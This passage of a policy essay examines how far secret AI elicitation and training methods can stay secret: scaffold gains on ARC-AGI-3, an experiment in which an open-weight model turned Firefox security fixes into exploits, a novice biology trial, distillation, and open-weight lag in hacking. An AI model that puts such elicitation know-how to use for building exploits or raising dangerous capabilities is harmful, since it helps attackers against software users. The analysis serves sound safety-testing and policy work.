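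Light fine-tuning is a short extra training run on well-chosen examples. It requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service from the company that runs the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques from all these families and found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost $50 million to train, a common estimate for GPT-4, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

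### Compute-equivalent gain

One technique might raise a mathematics score by 10 points and another might halve the errors on a translation test, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues convert such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

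compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that a plain model would need to match the improved model's score. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems without a calculator and 55% with one. If models without a calculator reach 55% only when trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

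If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a fivefold gain from elicitation equals about a year and a half of that progress. It also adds little or nothing to the training compute that counts toward legal thresholds.

Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The examples below show how their costs differ.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training (share of original compute) | Compute per answer |
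|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5× to 50× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold that explores many possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80× |
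| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |

A single answer costs so little that a user who needs only a few can easily pay two hundred times as much for each.

The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on comparisons published by the techniques' inventors, and inventors tend to choose tests on which their methods do well. The figure for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high, because the large model in the comparison had been trained on too little text for its size. The measure also becomes unreliable when extra training compute barely raises a score. On one hard mathematics test, extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for a combination of fine-tuning and taking the most common of many answers. No plain model of any size can browse the web, so comparing one with a web-browsing agent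 doesn't give a meaningful number.

A large gain on one test does not make a model better overall. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic and little else. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques aimed at the same task brings diminishing returns, much as efficiency gains in training overlap.

Developers have also built some of these techniques into their models since 2023. A reasoning model writes out its steps without being told to, so asking for them should now add little. A secret elicitation technique can therefore lose its value even if nobody leaks it.

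### One model, two setups

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can still depend on the software around a model. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It reached that score only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

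The main difference between the setups is memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the standard software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and left only brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at every move. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

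ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, both ways on its unpublished games. It reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Effort" means how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
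| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted software, the model did far better at the lowest effort than it did with the standard software at maximum effort. Someone who had only the standard software would have seen the score more than triple as they raised the effort from low to maximum, and could have concluded that they were near the model's limit. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

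OpenAI already used these two settings in its own products and offered them to customers, so they were not secret. The results show how much a setup can matter, but not how much the companies' unpublished methods would add. The games also depend heavily on memory over a long session, so the same settings might help much less with a short task.

Outsiders can find such gains too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its open-source toolkit for building agents raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. Strands Agents was promoting its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games. Stronger evidence comes from ARC Prize's annual contest on an older test, ARC-AGI-2. The winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, Faisal reports, and all the winning solutions are open source.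 Contestants could use a public test to check whether each change had helped. People trying to improve a model's hacking also have public tests, which is another reason to doubt that a secret hacking scaffold would stay secret for long.

### Exploits for about $1,000 each

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment on what an open-weight model can do for an attacker with little money. When developers publish the code of a security fix, they reveal that a flaw exists, and users remain exposed until they get the update. Epoch's researchers gave published fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, for about $1,000 of compute each.

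The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, and the six successful attacks account for only about 6% of that. Much of the rest went on preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Someone who obtained a finished setup could avoid part of that expense, which is where an elicitation secret would help an attacker most. The saving is hard to estimate because a research team has to pay for controlled conditions that a criminal might do without.

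Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of compute. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompting or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, so stronger open models should follow.

Defenders also benefit from these techniques. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the bug reports Firefox's developers get from AI improved sharply because the models became more capable and because Mozilla "dramatically improved" its techniques for steering them, running them in large numbers, and filtering out false alarms. If a company with a better method kept it secret, projects such as Firefox would find fewer of their own flaws before attackers did.

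### Access without skill

Epoch designed its experiment to mimic an unsophisticated hacker, but experienced AI researchers built the setup. A biology trial tested what happens when people without such experience get access to capable models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. About half used the internet alone, and the rest also used the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

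Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have had an effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

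Still, that benefit is modest for models that outperformed experts on written tests of biology, and poor elicitation may be part of the reason. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, yet 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to analyse. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave the wrong answer when participants needed specific DNA sequences and reagents. An expert might have noticed the mistakes and asked again. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The novices probably also lacked manual skill, which is easier to learn from a video than from text.

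The trial can't show whether novices mainly lack manual skill or the skill to question a model well. If they mainly lack questioning skill, somebody could build it into a scaffold, and a secret about how to do so would be dangerous. Better elicitation would help much less if the main problem is manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because later models, better tools and more experienced users could all raise the benefit. Current models are far stronger than those of mid-2025.

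For now, elicitation secrets seem more dangerous in hacking than in biology. One skilled person can build a hacking scaffold and share it with many unskilled people. The model can then do the whole task, and a computer can check the result. In biology, each user still has to do the laboratory work.

### How secrecy weakens safety testing

Governments, independent organisations and developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. An outside tester who lacks the best elicitation methods will underestimate what a model can do, and may call it safe when it isn't.

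ARC-AGI-3 shows how far a test can underestimate a model, though it is not a safety test. If a score above 50% meant that a model needed special protection, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort would have passed as harmless with 38.6% on the standard setup, although it could score 98.4%. OpenAI says that low scores on a public benchmark had surprised it before, and that it had found the testers' generic software was dropping the model's reasoning.

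The right test setup depends on the test's purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a way to keep comparisons between companies fair. When OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the score to the software around the model. That complaint is reasonable for a ranking, but a safety tester needs to know the highest score anyone could get from the model, because an attacker can use such software too.

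Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best available enhancements and treat the result as a lower bound, since people will find better enhancements later. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks.

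It is hard to know how large to make the buffer. If 38% had been the dangerous level on the public ARC games, a developer might have thought it cautious to act at 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the standard setup, yet two settings would have raised its score to 38%. Testers can estimate the gain from published methods but can only guess at the gain from secret ones, and a buffer large enough to cover every possibility would restrict many harmless models.

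Underestimating what a model can do is most damaging when the developer is about to publish the weights, because nobody can restrict the copies later if someone finds a better elicitation method.

### Sharing methods with vetted testers

A company can let testers use a method without publishing it, by sharing it privately with a few organisations it has vetted. Developers already make similar arrangements for access to models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai released the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

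Testers may not even need to know how a method works to measure its effect. In the adapted ARC-AGI-3 runs, OpenAI's system carried the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and ARC Prize could measure the effect without seeing that reasoning. A company could likewise offer a secret scaffold as a service that testers can run but not inspect.

This answers much of the objection to secrecy, but only if the company offers its best methods. The company may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and a tester who can't see inside the service will struggle to tell whether better methods exist. Requiring the company to supply the strongest setup it uses internally would help, if someone could check compliance.

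Private sharing works less well across companies, because a company has little commercial reason to share its secrets for tests of a rival's model. But an attacker could combine one company's leaked scaffold with another company's open-weight model, so the British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 would ideally have had the best methods known to any developer. A government institute could collect methods from several companies under a duty of confidentiality and try them on every important release, although the collection would be a valuable target for theft.

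## How know-how spreads without being stolen

A company's methods can spread even if no one steals them. Other developers publish the same ideas, employees change jobs, competitors learn from a new product what is possible, customers train their own models on the answers of the company's model, and researchers elsewhere make the same discoveries independently. If methods spread quickly enough in these five ways, better security achieves very little.

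How much a company gains by preventing theft depends on how quickly the other five routes spread its secrets. Suppose each of the five alone would take a year on average to bring a secret to competitors, and that the routes work independently and at a constant rate. Together they would take an average of 12/5 months, or 2.4. Adding theft as a sixth route of the same speed would cut this to two months, so preventing theft would gain the company 12 days. But if each of the five took ten years and theft still took one, the secret would last two years without theft and eight months with it, so preventing theft would gain 16 months.

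The companies evidently think theft is worth stopping. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and quotes a warning to investors from Anthropic that people seek jobs at Anthropic under false identities. Whether theft is worth stopping depends on how quickly a given recipient could learn a given method without it.

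### Publication by followers

Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, but the developers just behind them publish a lot. Lambert has listed the post-training recipes in recent technical reports. Z.ai's February 2026 paper on GLM-5 lists its post-training stages in order: training on worked examples, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on agent tasks and finally on general requests. Moonshot described the stages for Kimi K2.5 a month earlier. Such papers usually leave out the training tasks and the checks against cheating.

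Publishing a model's weights also reveals its design, because running the model requires knowing how its parts connect. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an outside expert who saw "genuine algorithmic innovations" in the model. One of them, its hybrid linear attention, drew praise. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention saves memory by keeping a running summary of fixed size, and a hybrid design uses both kinds. Other developers can copy this design from the released model without waiting for an explanation.

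A leading company can stop its own researchers from publishing, but it can't stop a follower who has found the same method. Followers have good reasons to publish, because openness wins them users and recruits they would otherwise struggle to get. A method therefore tends to stay secret only until a developer who benefits from publishing it works it out.

### People who change employers

An employee who moves to a competitor knows things that rarely appear in papers, such as which promising ideas failed and which published methods still worked in a large training run. The new employer can use this knowledge immediately. How much knowledge spreads this way is hard to measure, because neither the recruit nor the employer has any reason to keep a record.

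The risk rises quickly with the number of people who know a secret. If each of them has a one-in-ten chance of joining a competitor in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five people and 88% for 20. A company can slow the spread by telling fewer people, but its researchers then find it harder to build on one another's work. Dividing the knowledge works much better for a long training recipe than for an insight that fits in one sentence.

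This route mostly helps employers who can pay high salaries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It suggests that this is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. If so, know-how probably spreads faster between American companies than to China, and more slowly still to a state or firm that can offer neither high salaries nor enough chips to interest a good researcher.

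### Learning that something is possible

Competitors learn from a public result which research is worth funding. A developer trying an unproven idea must decide after each failure whether to continue, and will often give up on ideas that would have worked. If a competitor has already succeeded, the developer's own failures probably come from mistakes in the details, so it makes sense to keep trying. Other developers could see from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

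But competitors can learn much less from a product about how efficiently its developer trained it. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) compares prices per million tokens of output: $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. The differences reflect profit margins and the size of each model as well as the methods behind it, so a competitor couldn't tell from these prices that one of the developers had found a way to halve its training compute.

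A company that sells a model with a new ability reveals that the ability exists, but it can still hide the efficiency gain that made the model cheap to train.

### Distillation from a model's answers

Distillation spreads a model's abilities but not the methods that produced them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper in which a student model learned to match the probabilities a teacher model gave to each possible answer. Most developers now train the student only on the teacher's written answers.

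On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that the companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness", have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. The abilities they list include reasoning, software engineering and work as an agent. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it has made their work significantly faster and cheaper.

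China rejected the accusation the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also accused the Americans of a double standard, since US companies distil Chinese models. The six companies did not immediately comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Shepparton News reported that DeepSeek had said earlier that V3 was trained on text collected from the web and that the company had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models.

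The ministry is right that American companies use Chinese models in this way. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot published K2.5's weights for others to use, while the American companies forbid what the agencies describe.

The agencies make a stronger case that distillation took place than that it is the core of Chinese development. They report how much text the companies took, but not how much it improved the models. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, even though GPT-5 came out months after the original versions of both. They may mean later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names.

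Their most striking example is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so abilities can apparently pass from one model to another within 37 days. But distillation could have shaped only the late stages of K3's training, because pre-training takes weeks or months and Moonshot had probably finished most of it before Fable 5 was available.

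The amounts of data support the same conclusion. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens from other models would be less than a thousandth of the total. Ten billion tokens would still be a lot for post-training, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's post-training.

### What a student can learn from its teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to behave like its teacher. It can pick up how the teacher lays out a proof, when it checks its work and how it uses tools. The student's developer does not find out which tasks, scoring rules or efficiency tricks the teacher's developer used. If the leading company's secret is a better way to run reinforcement learning, distillation gives the follower some of the results without revealing the method.

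Distillation alone also does little to help a student model surpass its teacher, because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. A developer can improve on this by collecting many answers from the teacher and keeping only those that pass a test. If the teacher solves a problem in 30% of attempts, a student trained only on the correct solutions may solve it more often. The extra information comes from the test, though, and the method yields no training examples for problems the teacher never solves.

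To go further, the follower needs its own reinforcement learning. Distillation can make that much easier to start because it makes early successes more common. With a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. If distillation raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) calls a stronger model's outputs an excellent starting point for reasoning but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress.

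I think that essay is closer to the truth than the agencies are. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions after pre-training, and K3 has design features that nobody could have copied from an American model's answers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Even a temporary setback could matter. An article in Just Security argues that the US government has an interest in stopping distillation apart from the companies' commercial one, because the abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services.

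### Whether companies can stop distillation

Price hardly limits distillation. A billion tokens of output cost $50,000 at Fable's listed price, excluding charges for input. The agencies therefore recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they learn with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also harm honest customers who were wrongly suspected. Hiding a model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, withholds the most useful training material, but distillers can still train on the model's final answers and its visible actions as an agent.

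None of these defences applies to an open-weight teacher. The same billion tokens would cost $870 from DeepSeek V4, and a developer who runs the model on its own chips needs nobody's permission. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects developers to rely more on open-weight teachers as those models improve, which would remove the need to buy answers from Claude or GPT. A well-funded follower can therefore reproduce an ability, by distillation or otherwise, and publish the weights, after which anyone can distil from that model. An American company that blocks every distiller from its own models can delay that release, but it has no influence over who distils from the published model afterwards.

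### The same discovery twice in one month

Know-how can also spread through independent discovery, which secrecy can affect only by withholding hints. An event in October 2026 showed how closely two companies' discoveries can coincide, though it concerned a mathematics problem rather than a method for training AI.

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must determine whether some choice of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true, where each clause of the formula has at most three variables. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from around 1999, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The hypothesis is false if some algorithm can solve every case in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

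On October 26, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. An Anthropic model refuted it at about the same time, and the Russian science magazine N + 1 describes the two results as independent (Самойлова, 2026, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*). If they were, secrecy at one company would not have kept the other from finding the result.

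The two results probably came in the same month, after more than 25 years, because both companies' models had become good enough at about the same time and both companies tried them on famous open problems. Two unrelated strokes of luck would be a remarkable coincidence. The models had also learned from much the same published mathematics, which would make them likely to produce similar approaches.

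Such coincidences should be rarer for training know-how. Everyone in the field knew the hypothesis and what would refute it, while a developer often doesn't know that a competitor's trick exists. Checking a proof by computer also takes little computing power, but testing a training method at full scale may take thousands of chips. However, the leading developers all want cheaper training and more reliable agents, so they look for improvements in the same places.

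### Automated research and the shelf life of a secret

If AI systems do more of the research, competitors should rediscover most methods sooner. How much sooner depends on the experiments. Suppose a competitor would take T months to find a method, a share e of that time goes on experiments that automation can't speed up, and AI makes the rest of the work s times faster. The new time is:

T′ = T × (e + (1 − e)/s)

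Suppose a secret would take competitors 12 months to rediscover, and AI makes all of that work except the experiments ten times faster. If experiments account for a tenth of the 12 months, the secret now lasts 2.3 months. If they account for four fifths, it lasts 9.8 months. Automation therefore shortens the life of a clever prompt or a small change to a formula much more than the life of a method whose benefit appears only in huge training runs. Many past innovations needed little compute to test, and such secrets would lose their value first.

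The leader's advantage doesn't necessarily shrink when methods stay secret for less time. A company that finds ten useful methods a year and keeps each secret for 12 months has ten secrets at any time. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the company finds 100 a year and keeps each secret for 1.2 months, so it still has ten. But each secret would be worth less effort to guard. The research model that keeps producing them would be worth much more, and a company can protect a file of model weights better than an idea in an employee's head.

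This all assumes that competitors have research models about as good as the leader's. A follower whose best model is months behind will rediscover methods more slowly, unless the leader sells access to its own research model. Customers could then ask that model to look for the methods the leader is hiding. The leader could train it to refuse such requests, but they would be hard to tell apart from ordinary research on making models cheaper.

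### Who can use each route

A small group can use published scaffolds and prompts and download open-weight models. With some technical skill, it might also fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers. It has little use for news that a new training method is possible, and it can't hire a researcher from a leading company or run experiments on thousands of chips.

A state or firm with little compute but good engineers has more options. It can follow published recipes, distil from open-weight models and rediscover methods that take little compute to test. It can also reproduce a result that a competitor has demonstrated if this takes only modest compute, as it did for basic reasoning models. For the most part, only rich rivals can hire experienced staff from the leaders, test methods at full scale or run automated research that needs many experiments.

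But those rich rivals often pass on what they find. If a rival takes six months to learn a method and publishes it six months later, compute-poor actors get it after a year without discovering anything themselves. To delay those actors for longer, a company has to slow the rivals that publish or persuade them to stop.

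## How far behind the leaders followers have been

Small groups and many compute-poor actors get a capability only when a better-equipped developer publishes a model that has it. The usual measure of their wait is the frontier lag, the time a follower, usually an open-weight model, takes to match a capability after a leading model reaches it. Recent estimates range from two to ten months. Secrecy can have delayed followers by at most this lag, which also depends on differences in compute, data and release policy.

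### General ability

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the dates on which closed and open-weight models first reached each level of the index. Open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for part of 2024.

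In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a slightly different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, but the test was lenient toward followers. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times on resampled data, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the estimates. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average would have been six months.

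Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, but the margins of error overlap so much that the two models might be equally capable. The interval around the 2025 estimate of the lag includes four months, so the two results don't establish that the lag grew.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days and made no allowance for noise. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's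 Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

The lag at release is normally shorter than the average lag over time, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If each new open-weight model starts two months behind and stays the best one for three months, the average lag is 3.5 months.

Both indices draw on tests that have a maximum score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, instead estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed models on this measure. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

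### Hacking ability

Dangerous abilities may spread at a different rate from general ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

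AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or persistence.

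In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity, using a version of its index for that field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

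Epoch estimated a longer lag for open-weight models than AISI did, and much of the difference comes from Epoch counting back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and counting from that date gives a lag of roughly four to five months. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, which measured hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, put the lag at 5.7 months.

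Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general lag suggests, which was only 95 days on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. In the British and American browser-exploit test, K3 scored 32.2%, less than half the leading American models' average, The Decoder reported. Those models reached the highest level, running arbitrary code on the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 reached it in none.

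### Why the figures differ

Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions end up in their training data. Private tests are harder to prepare for. One measure of how far open-weight models lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model doing the same. Across 17 tests in spring 2026, the lag by this measure was four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

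Some of that difference may come from the testing. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Some of the private tests were also not fully private, and OpenAI had access to one. If that helped closed models reach a score early, it made the lag look longer than it was.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. It then gave several models two programming tests: SWE-bench Verified, a public test that requires models to fix real software, and PortBench, which CAISI has not published and which requires them to rewrite a program in another language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the models' scores.

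| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Training for the public test could explain why the gap was smaller there, but scores near the top of a test also leave less room for a gap. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one, but Opus 4.8's were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. So training for public tests may be only part of the explanation, and some models may be better than others at rewriting programs.

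The measured lag also depends on which tasks are tested and how an index weights them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking, the reverse of the pattern with K3. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used different tests, on which R1 still trailed by 12 points. It puts the lag at 8.5 months, ending when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025.

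The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time to catch up roughly halved with each generation of models. In the latest generation, an open-weight model passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. AISI's hacking results also suggest that the lag has narrowed. But on the 17 benchmarks, the lag has grown since R1 came out in January 2025. Both findings could be true if followers have concentrated on programming and agents and neglected other abilities. Three generations are also a very small sample for inferring a trend.

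### What a lag shows about secrecy

The measurements start on the day a leading model is released, which can be long after its developer built it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. The time a follower needed to match a leader is therefore:

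time to match = measured lag + leader's private period − follower's private period

For example, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before it planned to publish the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 private for 114 days, Moonshot needed at most 64 + 114 − 12 = 166 days to match it, or about five and a half months. The true figure would be lower, because Moonshot must have had the model for some time before launching it.

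A model can also improve without a new release. AISI tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. These figures leave out models that companies never release, so the actual lag may be longer than any of them.

Someone waiting to download a model cares only about the public dates. The full time to match is more useful for judging secrecy, because it puts a rough upper limit on how long secrecy delayed the follower. If a follower matched an ability within six months, secrecy probably didn't delay it by much more than that. Working out how much of the six months was due to secrecy is much harder.

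Ideally, researchers would compare the actual lag with the lag that would have occurred if the leader had published all its methods along with the model. Nobody can observe that second lag, so researchers have to estimate how much of the actual lag comes from causes other than secrecy and subtract it.

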